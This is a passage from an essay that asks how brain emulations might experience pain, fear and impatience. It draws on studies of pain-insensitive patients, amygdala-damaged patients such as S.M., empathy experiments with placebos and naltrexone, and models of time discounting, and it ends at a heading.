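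She also scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She had been forgetful for years, losing her keys and forgetting words mid-sentence.

Habib and colleagues found that she has a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. She is also missing a stretch of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four people used for comparison, and roughly three times as much of two related substances. Her son is missing the same stretch but doesn't have the variant, and he feels less pain than most people but more than she does.

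Cameron may be calm because the enzyme affects anxiety directly, or because she has had so few painful experiences to worry about. Habib and colleagues cite evidence for a direct effect. People and mice with the same common variant show less anxious behaviour and learn faster that something they feared has become safe. If this effect explains Cameron's calm, an engineer who copied her chemistry to relieve an emulation's pain would also reduce its anxiety and might impair its memory.

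One patient and four comparisons are too few to show how such an edit would work in anyone else. Drugs that block the enzyme have so far failed in clinical trials, including one for knee arthritis. Cameron's brain developed with this chemistry, so the same change in an adult might do much less.

### Can someone who feels no pain understand it in others?

According to one theory, people understand another person's pain by partly recreating it in their own brains. Seeing someone get hurt and being hurt both activate the front of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment in which people who watched an actor receive painful heat felt more pain from heat themselves, especially if they liked the actor. If empathy depends on recreating pain, people who have never felt pain should lack something that others use to understand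 another person's pain.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The patients knew about as well as other people how much a situation described in words would hurt, and they were about as likely to see pain in people's faces. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the injured person made no sound and didn't visibly react, they rated the pain lower and reacted less strongly than other people did.

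Their ratings also varied more from one patient to another. Patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy rated the accidents as more painful, while the comparison group showed no such relationship. Empathetic patients could apparently make up for some of their missing experience of pain by thinking about what the other person was going through.

In a brain-imaging study published in 2009, Danziger's team found normal activity in the insula and cingulate cortex when patients who could not feel pain saw others in pain. The team had expected weaker activity, according to *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). According to The Psychologist, the patients' empathy scores were related to activity in midline brain areas that help people take someone else's perspective. There was no such relationship in people who could feel pain.

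The normal activity might mean that the insula and cingulate cortex can represent pain that the person has never had. But these regions also respond to many other striking events, so the activity may only show that the pictures got the patients' attention. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* quotes Marco Loggia, a researcher who was not an author of the study, asking how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. He suggests that they may use the same brain regions as the patients.

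### Painkillers and other people's pain

An emulated adult who lost pain would have felt it for years before the scan, so experiments that temporarily reduce people's pain are closer to this case than studies of people who have never felt it.

*Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 102 people in a brain scanner. About half took an inactive pill that the researchers presented as a strong painkiller. Each participant then received electric shocks and watched another person in the room receive them. The people who had taken the pill found their own shocks less painful. They also thought the other person's shocks hurt less and found them less unpleasant to watch, although they knew that person had taken no medicine.

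Believing you have taken a painkiller can make your body release its own opioids, so the team then gave the fake painkiller to 50 new people. Half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. Naltrexone largely cancelled the fake painkiller's effects on their own pain and on their response to the other person's pain.

This suggests that opioids affect something shared by feeling pain and responding to other people's pain. But people who expect to feel less pain may also assume that others feel less. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this problem by giving 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, and telling them that both would improve the brain scans. They predicted that blocking opioids would make pain worse and increase empathy. Instead, people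 on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found the other person's shocks less unpleasant to watch, although their ratings of how much pain the other person felt did not clearly change.

The table gives the changes as standardised effect sizes, where a minus sign means a lower rating.

| Experiment | Own pain | Other person's pain | Unpleasantness of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake painkiller against no pill (Rütgen and colleagues, 102 people) | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
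| Naltrexone added to fake painkiller (Rütgen and colleagues, 50 people) | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| Naltrexone alone (Braunstein and colleagues, 35 people) | −0.43 | −0.21, not significant | −0.36 |

In all three experiments, people's own pain and their response to the other person's pain changed in the same direction. Naltrexone's unexpected effect still makes the last experiment awkward evidence for the theory. The drug also made no clear difference to how long people could keep a hand in cold water.

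Two other experiments by the same group gave weaker support. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) tested 45 people who had a fake anaesthetic gel put on their right hands and then saw pictures of injured hands. If people recreated pain in the matching part of their own bodies, the gel should have reduced their empathy for right hands most, but it did not. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain* compared 45 people who had taken a fake painkiller with 45 who had not. Those who had taken it made less physical effort to spare someone else pain but did not differ in empathy, so the earlier result failed to replicate.

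All these experiments come from one laboratory in Vienna, and Braunstein and colleagues say that the fake-painkiller studies have not yet been independently replicated. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a related experiment from elsewhere, in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or an inactive pill. Those who took paracetamol found blasts of loud noise less unpleasant and thought that others would too. They also felt less distress and concern about other people hearing the blasts.

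Painkillers seem to have little effect, if any, on everyday empathy and helpfulness. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 940 people, mostly young adults in Austria and Germany. Those who took painkillers more often rated themselves no less empathetic or helpful. Few took them frequently, though, and paracetamol wears off within a day, so the survey could easily have missed a short-lived effect.

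### Losing pain and never having had it

An emulated adult in a body that cannot be injured would still remember what a burn felt like. They would be in much the same position as most people who comfort an injured friend, who are not in pain at the time. If something also reduced the emulated adult's capacity for pain, the painkiller experiments give some reason to expect less distress at the sight of an injury, but little reason to expect them to forget that injuries hurt.

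A mind that had never felt pain might be more like Danziger's patients. If someone grew a brain model from a single simulated cell and raised it in a harmless body, it could learn from other people that burns hurt and recognise pain in a face. It might still underestimate the pain of someone who suffered quietly. Paul says he finds it hard to show empathy to people in pain because he cannot feel it himself. Some patients in Danziger's study did better, which suggests that such difficulties are not inevitable.

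Neither group closely matches an emulated adult who can no longer feel pain. The patients' brains developed without pain, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that this may have changed how they respond to other people's pain. The people in the painkiller experiments lost only some of their pain, for an hour or two. Nobody knows how well an adult would judge other people's pain after a century of feeling none.

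### Pain that needs no injury

Pain scientists often say that nociception is neither sufficient nor necessary for pain. A reader of IASP's *What about congenital insensitivity to pain?* objected that people whose nociceptors don't work never feel pain, which seems to make nociception necessary. But *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) summarises a possible exception, a patient with congenital insensitivity whose only experience of pain was a headache after a bereavement. The case report suggests that grief can hurt physically because the brain regulates pain and the distress of separation in similar ways.

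Other evidence for that explanation is mixed. Paracetamol has reduced people's reports of hurt feelings, but Rütgen and colleagues note that more detailed brain imaging has cast doubt on whether rejection and physical pain depend on the same processes. Either way, rejection and bereavement do not require damaged tissue, so the woman at the harmless stove could still be badly hurt if her husband left her.

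Physical pain could continue as well. More than half of people who lose a limb later feel pain that seems to come from it. Some researchers attribute this mainly to changes in the brain, and others to abnormal signals from the cut nerves. Injecting local anaesthetic near the point where those nerves enter the spinal cord can temporarily stop the pain, which supports the second explanation in at least some patients. A brain scan would copy any changes in the brain but not the cut nerves. An emulated amputee might therefore still feel pain in a healthy virtual arm.

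Some chronic pain also continues after the injured tissue has healed, because the nervous system can keep producing pain after months of strong signals from the injury. If part of the cause is in the brain, giving an emulated person a healthy virtual back might not cure their backache. Researchers would then need to treat the brain model itself, or retrain it with harmless movement.

### Virtual painkillers

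Animals would probably be emulated before people, and they could not tell us what hurt. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that at a 2013 congress in New York, Sandberg proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. He later argued that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He told Live Science that people are unlikely to agree on whether software can suffer, so he recommends caution.

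A virtual painkiller could work in several ways. Blocking Nav1.7 in the virtual nerves would imitate an SCN9A mutation and stop pain signals before they reached the brain model. Imitating an opioid would reduce pain by acting in the spinal cord and brain. An edit based on asymbolia might let the mouse detect an injury without minding it, but on Klein's reading it could also make the mouse indifferent to other dangers.

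Each of these changes would make the mouse a less accurate copy. That would not matter in a study of how mice recognise smells, if the painkiller did not affect smell, but it would defeat the purpose of testing a new treatment for pain. Sandberg also suggests leaving out the pain systems, which would be a larger change because a mouse that had never felt pain would have learned different things. Researchers who wanted emulated mice to replace living ones would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid suffering that might not exist.

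They would also need to check that the painkiller had worked, and looking for activity in the brain areas that usually respond to pain would not be enough. Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, quotes a study of two people with congenital insensitivity to pain. When their skin was pressed hard enough to hurt anyone else, those areas responded normally, although neither person felt pain. A mouse whose brain scan suggested suffering might therefore be comfortable. Keeping still would not show that the painkiller had worked either, because a mouse in pain might also keep still.

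Sandberg warns that faulty early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations. If the damage itself caused pain, numbing the virtual skin would not help, just as better skin would not help the emulated amputee. The safest response might be to pause the model, which would stop the pain even if nobody could find its source.

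## How do people without fear behave?

Fear can prevent harm before any pain occurs, so an emulation that someone could delete or cheat painlessly may need fear more than it needs pain. A few people have lost most of their fear through brain damage, and their lives show which kinds of caution they lost with it.

### Fast reactions and slow appraisal

Suppose a hiker sees something long and thin on the path. Signals from her eyes reach the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and then the amygdala, a small cluster of neurons on each side of the brain. *Wired to Connect* quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's description of the fast and slow pathways between the two, which Nesse blames for fears that persist despite reassurance. The fast "low road" runs directly from thalamus to amygdala and carries only a crude picture, which is enough to make her freeze and speed up her heart.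 The slow "high road" passes through the cortex first and can distinguish a snake from a stick. Most evidence for the low road comes from rats, and researchers disagree about how much it matters in people.

Much of human defence takes place before any threat appears, as when a hiker puts on thick boots in case she meets a snake. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes a series of stages. People imagine dangers they might meet and make their surroundings safer. If a possible threat appears, they turn their attention to it, then watch it, predict what it will do and look for safety.

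LeDoux now thinks it is a mistake to call all of this fear. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022), he argues that people inherited a defensive survival circuit, which detects threats and starts the body's response. In his view, fear is a conscious experience that circuits in the cortex produce. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarises his snake example, in which a hiker may know that snakes are dangerous but is afraid only once she thinks of the snake as a danger to *her*. Not everyone uses the word this way. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, writes that scientists who study fear have reached no consensus about it.

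If LeDoux is right, an emulation with its amygdala disabled might no longer jump at snakes but still be able to dread a diagnosis or a deletion notice. The closest thing to a test is the case of a woman whose amygdalae no longer work.

### S.M. and the snakes

S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain but left most of the rest intact. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers tried to frighten her when she was 44.

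They first took her to an exotic pet shop. For years she had told them that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid both. But she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they were not safe. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. Her fear never rose above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she explained her behaviour as curiosity.

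At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors and laughed at the actors who jumped out at her. She frightened one of them by poking him in the head. She also watched ten clips from scary films and felt little or no fear, although she said most people would be scared. Other clips made her laugh or cry out in disgust, so she could still feel other emotions.

For three months, a handheld computer asked S.M. at random moments to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. Across 156 checks, she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. On average, she rated "fearless" highest.

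People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, she nearly died in an act of domestic violence, and she has received explicit death threats. Police reports support her account. In many of these situations she acted without urgency, and she remembers feeling angry and upset but not afraid. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty in noticing and avoiding threats has probably contributed to these dangers. She also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, so neighbours who do feel fear may have faced some of the same dangers.

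Two psychologists who interviewed S.M. without knowing about her condition thought her resilient, even heroic. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that her fearlessness may make her immune to post-traumatic stress disorder.

S.M. also trusts people others would avoid. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* describes an experiment in which three patients with damage to both amygdalae, including S.M., judged photographs of strangers. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, such patients reliably rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do. This may harm them less than it seems, because although most people agree about which faces look untrustworthy, *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that there is no evidence they are right.

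The most important result for emulations is that S.M. touched snakes even though she knew they were dangerous and said she avoided them. However, generalising from her is risky. Her damage began early in life, and *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that about half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in others normally, which S.M. does not. The paper also describes infant monkeys that showed more fear during social encounters after losing their amygdalae.

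### One breath of carbon dioxide

Researchers finally frightened S.M. with carbon dioxide. She and two identical twins with the same disease, B.G. and A.M., each took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which creates a strong feeling of suffocation but is harmless in a single breath. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007) had earlier tested several concentrations on 64 healthy people and found that higher doses produced stronger, panic-like distress.

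All three patients panicked. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes how they gasped, became distressed and tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they called the feeling panic and said it was completely new to them. The researchers had expected them not to panic, because in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

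Only 3 of the 12 healthy people who took the same breath panicked. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* therefore suggests that a working amygdala may help to hold panic back. Suppose the damage made no difference, and six of the fifteen people were going to panic anyway. The chance that all three patients would be among those six is

6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 ≈ 4%

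This is suggestive, but two of the three patients are identical twins and may have panicked for some other reason that they share.

The patients could feel terror once their bodies signaled danger, but the mask did not make them nervous beforehand. The Psychologist reports that they showed no anxiety while the researchers prepared the equipment, unlike the healthy people who went on to panic.

Carbon dioxide acts on the brain as well as the lungs, so the team later tried a drug that works mainly outside the brain. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues injected the twins with isoproterenol, which resembles adrenaline and makes the heart race. Both became anxious. B.G. also felt breathless and panicked, while A.M. did neither. All 15 healthy volunteers given the same dose felt breathless, but only 4 panicked, so A.M.'s lack of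 breathlessness may not explain why she stayed calmer.

The signals that caused the patients' fear came from inside their bodies. Nature (2013) reports that Justin Feinstein, first author of the carbon dioxide study, thought the brainstem and the insula might produce this fear. Removing an emulation's amygdala would therefore not make it fearless. If its virtual body sent signals of suffocation, it could panic as S.M. did.

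An emulation has no physical blood, so the carbon dioxide level in its virtual body is a number that a designer could fix permanently at a healthy value. The person would then never suffocate, but their brain would still have its suffocation alarm. S.M. had gone through muggings and death threats without anything she recognised as panic, yet a single breath of air rich in carbon dioxide caused it. An emulated man who had breathed easily for a century might likewise panic the first time a software fault changed the number.

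Leaving out the lungs would not necessarily be safer. People can feel short of breath when the brain sends commands to breathe and the expected sensations from the chest do not follow. A brain model without virtual lungs might keep sending those commands and get no sensations back. If that felt like suffocation, the person could not relieve it by taking a breath.

### Patients who refused to sacrifice anyone

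Some people with Urbach-Wiethe disease in Namaqualand, South Africa, have damage only to the basolateral part of the amygdala, which receives information from the cortex. The central part, which helps trigger defensive reactions, still works, so unlike S.M., these patients are not fearless. Their choices show what the amygdala contributes besides fear.

Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, gave 50 dilemmas to five of these patients and to 11 healthy people from the same area. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it, which would kill one person instead. All 11 healthy people said they would flip the switch, but none of the patients would. In another, testing a vaccine would kill one person and save millions. All but one of the healthy people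 accepted this, and every patient refused.

Across all the dilemmas that involved sacrificing a life, the patients agreed to the proposed action 61 percentage points less often. In moral dilemmas without a sacrifice, the difference was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. The patients understood what would happen if they refused. In interviews afterwards, four of the five said they could not sacrifice the person because it was too upsetting or painful, and the fifth could not explain her choice.

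Van Honk and colleagues explain this with two ways of choosing. A "model-based" choice depends on what an action will lead to:

value of an action = sum of (chance of each outcome × value of that outcome)

A person making a "model-based" choice compares the outcomes of each action. If each death counts as −1, flipping the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so they flip the switch. A "model-free" choice relies on the value that the person has learned to attach to the action itself, and killing someone has a very negative value however many people it saves. Experiments on rodents suggest that model-based choice depends on the basolateral amygdala, so a person in whom it no longer works may be left with only the aversion to killing.

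Damage elsewhere in the brain also changes these judgments. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, also tended to reject sacrifice and became more emotionally aroused than other people during the task. Koenigs, Young and colleagues found in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* that six patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes accepted sacrifice unusually often. An engineer could not assume that reducing an emotion would always make an emulation colder or always make it kinder.

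The same South African group had already studied trust using a game in which a player decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenters increase the amount before it arrives, and the stranger chooses how much to send back. *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2013) reports that the patients sent nearly twice as much as healthy people. The patients did not expect more money back or think that people were more trustworthy, and they took no unusual risks when nobody else was involved.

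A later experiment makes it hard to call these patients generous. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's generosity falls as the recipient becomes less close to them. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Region Found to Regulate Social Generosity*, the patients were as generous as other people to close friends but more selfish towards acquaintances and strangers. The two results may be compatible if the damage makes it harder to adjust a gift to the situation, so that the patients give too much in one game and too little in another. This explanation came after the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

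### What can five patients prove?

The trolley result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the damage made no difference, and five of the sixteen people were going to refuse anyway, the probability that those five would be the five patients is 1 in 4,368. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if 45% of all such patients would flip the switch, all five patients in a group this size would refuse about one time in 20.

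The larger problem is that the patients are so alike. They have the same genetic disease, come from the same region and, like the healthy people in the study, all belong to the Dutch Reformed Church. Their brains may also have adapted to the damage over many years. Nobody knows whether an adult from another culture would change in the same way if an engineer suddenly switched off the same neurons.

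A small sample matters less when one case can refute a general claim. S.M. panicked without an amygdala, so the claim that fear requires one is false. But we can't infer from her visit to the pet shop what most people would do without an amygdala.

### Are fearless people callous?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks, and found that psychopathic people sweated less than others while they waited for the shock. He concluded that they feel too little fear. According to this theory, most children learn not to hit or steal partly because they fear the consequences, and a fearless child does not learn this. If the theory is right, an emulation that nobody could punish might also become callous.

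*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists similarities between psychopathic people and patients with amygdala damage. Both groups startle less when something threatens them, are slow to learn that a signal predicts a shock, and have trouble recognising fear in other people.

Other experiments do not fit Lykken's theory. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* compared "secondary" psychopaths, who are anxious, with "primary" ones, who are not. The theory should apply best to the primary group, but that group learned to fear a signal normally, while the anxious group learned poorly. Both groups had stronger amygdala responses than ordinary people. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* combined nine studies of 801 male offenders and found practically no correlation (−0.005) between their bodily responses to threat and the antisocial,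 impulsive side of psychopathy. Some researchers think that psychopathic people respond weakly to threats because they are paying attention to something else. Others suggest that some of them enjoy being frightened, an explanation proposed in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*.

The amygdala patients are a more direct objection. S.M. has been the victim of many crimes and has never been convicted of one. The South Africans would not kill one person to save millions. S.M.'s diary gives some reason for concern, because she never reported guilt or shame, and both help restrain people from harming others. But the researchers did not collect diaries from healthy people, and someone who had done nothing wrong for three months might also have had little guilt or shame to report.

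Kindness may depend more on noticing other people's fear than on feeling afraid oneself. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* describes studies in which people who had given a kidney to a stranger were better than most at recognising fearful faces and had a larger right amygdala. S.M. is bad at recognising such faces, and the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes* links this to the amygdala's role in directing attention to other people's eyes. If noticing fear matters more to kindness than feeling it, an emulation that cannot be hurt could still be kind, as long as it still noticed when others were frightened.

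### No fear, or nothing to fear?

S.M. cannot feel afraid of a snake. An emulated woman whose body cannot be hurt can still feel this fear, but the two might sometimes behave alike. Both might walk up to a cobra, S.M. because it does not frighten her and the emulated woman because she has met a hundred virtual cobras and none has harmed her.

The two women would behave differently when something really threatened them. The emulated woman's amygdala would still work, so her old fear of snakes could return and she could learn new fears, while S.M. keeps encountering dangers and learns little from them. The patients are therefore evidence about an edited brain, not evidence that having a body that cannot be hurt would make anyone reckless.

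An emulation could not see or hear deletion coming, so fast reactions would be useless against it. She would have to depend on the early stages that Mobbs and colleagues describe, which are imagining the danger and preparing for it. A warning could frighten the emulated woman and keep her awake until she had arranged more backups. Someone with S.M.'s damage would understand the same warning and might do nothing about it. S.M.'s calm response to death threats is the nearest evidence we have, though those threats came from people in front of her. A promise to be careful would not be enough, because S.M.'s stated dislike of snakes had little effect on what she did. It would be safer to have automatic backups and a rule that nobody could delete the emulation without a second person's consent.

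A harmless body does not make up for missing caution when the threat is deception. Losing the sense that a face looks shifty would matter little in a virtual world, where a swindler could choose any face, but it would be worse to stop learning from betrayal. Brain imaging in *Basolateral and central amygdala orchestrate how we learn whom to trust* suggests that two parts of the amygdala contribute to this learning as people play repeatedly with an honest partner and a dishonest one. According to *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, patients who neglect the risk of betrayal may attract people who exploit them. An emulation with similar damage could keep giving the same thief access to its files. One without such damage should stay wary even in a harmless body, because each loss to fraud would teach it to be more suspicious.

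The South African patients suggest that someone can be strongly unwilling to harm others even after the amygdala has lost part of its function. That reluctance concerns deliberate harm, so it would not help someone who failed to notice a danger. S.M. walked ahead of five strangers into the dark and called to them to follow. The monsters there were actors, but she would need something other than fear to recognize a real danger.

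## Would a mind that need not age or die be more patient?

Impatience can benefit an animal even if it never notices any danger, because it may die before a larger reward arrives. A mind that need not age or die would lose this reason to hurry, but it might not become much more patient, because the risk of death seems to explain only a small part of human impatience. Copying an emulation or speeding it up could even favour more impatience.

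### A blackbird waiting for raspberries

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. At any moment a flock of crows, which don't care about ripeness, may arrive and eat the lot. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they have not come yet. If it is a constant h, the chance that the berries are still there after a time t is exp(−ht), meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −ht. The bird should therefore value them at

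present value = value when ripe × exp(−ht)

At a hazard rate of 0.1 a day, berries that will ripen in five days are worth 61% as much as berries that are ripe now. A hawk that might kill the bird matters in the same way as the crows, since either could stop the bird from eating the berries, so the bird should add the two hazard rates. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said 2018) gives the general rule that someone with only a 60% chance of receiving a reward should value it at 60% of what it would be worth now.

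The bird probably doesn't know how often crows come. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this uncertainty changes the shape of the curve. Suppose low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging exp(−ht) over every possible h gives

∫ (1/k) exp(−h/k) exp(−ht) dh = 1 / (1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, because berries that have lasted ten days are probably in a place that crows seldom visit.

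The table compares a reward of 100 with a reward of 130 that arrives five days later.

| Reward | Value now if the hazard rate is known to be 0.1 a day | Value now if it is uncertain, with a mean of 0.1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 today | 100 | 100 |
| 130 in 5 days | 79 | 87 |
| 100 in 10 days | 37 | 50 |
| 130 in 15 days | 29 | 52 |

A bird chooses between 100 today and 130 in five days, and also between 100 in ten days and 130 in 15. If it knows the hazard rate, it prefers the smaller reward in both pairs. If it is uncertain about the rate, it prefers 100 in the first pair but 130 in the second. People show the same preference reversal in experiments.

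People also seem to change their minds as a date approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin borrow an example from two other economists. In February, most of us would rather do seven hours of tax forms on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but by the end of March we would put the work off. Sozou's model does not predict this change of mind. If ten days pass without crows, the bird has reason to think they are rarer than it feared, and its estimate of the hazard rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The 130 due in five days is then worth 130/1.25 = 104, and the bird keeps waiting.

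Dasgupta and Maskin explain the change of mind differently. Fruit sometimes ripens early, and part of the appeal of a large, late crop is that it might. As the days pass and it doesn't, an early harvest becomes less likely, which lowers the value of the large crop more than that of a small one that was due soon anyway. A bird that then switches to the small crop is behaving sensibly. Switching is a mistake only in unusual situations, such as a laboratory where nothing ever comes early or a virtual world that delivered every reward exactly on schedule.

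### How much does the risk of death explain?

Suppose a woman would be equally happy with £100 now or £130 in a year. Her discount rate r satisfies 130 × exp(−r) = 100, so r is the natural logarithm of 1.3, or about 26% a year. If she has a 1% chance of dying within the year, that risk accounts for about one twenty-sixth of her discounting. If the risk disappeared and nothing else about her changed, she would want about £128.70 to wait a year, instead of £130.

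In surveys, the risk of death explains even less of people's discounting. *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) cites a study of 53 countries in which people discounted rewards by 46% over a year, while their average risk of dying in that year was 0.148%, about one three-hundredth as much. But estimates of discounting vary widely. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments with a mean of about 33% a year. Economists who model whole economies usually assume about 5%, and a 1% risk of death would be a fifth of that.

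The risk of death also doesn't match how people discount over time. It rises with age after childhood, so if people discounted only because they might die, they should discount distant years more steeply than near ones. In experiments, they do the opposite. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, suggests how mortality could still explain this. People don't know how frail they are, and each year they survive is evidence that they are sturdier than they might have been. If they learn this quickly enough, the risk they expect could fall even as their bodies age.

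All these calculations assume that a risk of death adds to the discount rate one for one. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, rejects that assumption. He supposes that people especially want to avoid a life that is both short and joyless. They would then enjoy more while young in case they die early, so even a small risk of death could make them very impatient.

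To show the size of this effect, Bommier assumes that 30-year-old Americans in 1937 had a discount rate of 4%. By 1960 the risk of dying at 30 had fallen sharply. This lowers the discount rate at that age by 0.25 percentage points in the standard model, but by 1.7 and 1.9 points in two versions of his. After 1960 the risk at 30 changed little while life expectancy kept rising, and in his model impatience slowly rose again because an early death now meant losing more years, which gave people more to insure against.

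Bommier points out that we can't distinguish his model from the standard one using data on people who all face the same risks. Comparing groups with different risks is more informative. Poorer and less educated Americans die younger and discount the future more steeply, and the gap in discounting is much larger than the gap in death rates. This fits his model, but poverty could also make people impatient directly.

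Even if Bommier is right, a safe emulation might not be much more patient than the person it came from. Suppose it never ages and has the same small risk of deletion every year. If its life stays equally good and its aversion to risk stays the same however long it has lived, his formula gives a discount rate equal to the risk of deletion plus an amount that does not shrink as the emulation becomes safer. It does not shrink because an emulation with a tenth of the risk can expect to live ten times as long, so deletion would take ten times as much life from it.

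### Other reasons to hurry

Someone who promises a reward may not deliver it. Halevy treats a broken promise like any other hazard, and this risk could easily produce hyperbolic discounting. You might doubt that a new acquaintance will repay you next week, but if they would still repay you after a year, one more week adds little doubt. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) also treat doubt about a promised payoff as a source of discounting, in addition to any preference for having things sooner.

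An emulation would inherit the original person's doubts about whether promised rewards will arrive, though experience might change them. By Sozou's reasoning, an emulated woman whose virtual bank had kept every promise for 50 years should expect it to keep the next one. If her employer often broke its promises, immortality would not make her more willing to wait for her wages.

Waiting can also be a disadvantage when the reward is certain to arrive. Mell and colleagues start from the fact that an animal can invest what it collects. Food becomes muscle, which helps the animal find more food or escape a predator. If it waits for food, it loses what it would have gained from that investment in the meantime. Extra muscle or shelter matters most to those who have little, so the model predicts that they will be the least patient. The same principle could apply to a newly copied emulation with no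 savings, even if nothing could kill it.

Mell and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from the television series *Atlanta*. Earn, who is broke, could pawn his phone for $90. Instead, a friend persuades him to make a series of trades that end in a share of a dog-breeding venture, which should pay $800 in eight months. Earn is dismayed when he learns about the delay, because his daughter needs the money today.

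Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, objects that Earn will also need to eat in eight months. Present need makes someone impatient only if the money matters more now than it will later. In the model, this happens when people are close to a threshold below which they cannot meet their basic needs. They can be fairly sure that a little extra money would help today, but by next year they may be well above the threshold or far below it, where the same sum would probably make less difference. People who are slightly better off should be patient, because they can meet their needs today but might not be able to next year.

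How patient people below the threshold should be depends on whether they can recover. In one version of the model, which Du Buisson de Courson calls "game over", falling short has permanent effects, as an eviction might, and people far below the threshold should take whatever they can get now. In another, called "hibernation", they gain nothing in the present but keep their chances for the future, so they should be extremely patient.

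Unlike a person, an emulation could literally hibernate. If an operator stored an emulation that had run out of money and restarted it once funds arrived, the emulation would have little reason to accept a bad deal. If the operator deleted it instead, it should accept almost any payment that kept it running. Its patience would then depend more on how the operator handled unpaid bills than on how long the emulation could live in principle.

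Some researchers, including Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues, have suggested that poor people discount future rewards more because they are more likely to die before receiving them. Du Buisson de Courson replies that about ten million Americans a year take payday loans at around 400% annual interest. These loans last only weeks, and the risk of dying in that time is negligible. Hunger also affects how much people discount, although a missed meal hardly changes anyone's life expectancy. An emulation whose virtual body never sent hunger signals might therefore be more patient from its first day, regardless of how long it will live.

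Finally, people may have trouble thinking about the distant future. Halevy describes a proposal by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that people simplify a choice by ignoring whatever looks similar between the options. If they can have a smaller sum in ten years or a larger one in eleven, the dates seem alike, so they choose the larger sum. The delay matters more when the choice is between today and next year, because those dates seem different. Daniel Read has found that people discount more in total when a delay is divided into shorter parts. Neither habit depends on danger, and a scan would presumably copy both.

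### When people expect to live longer

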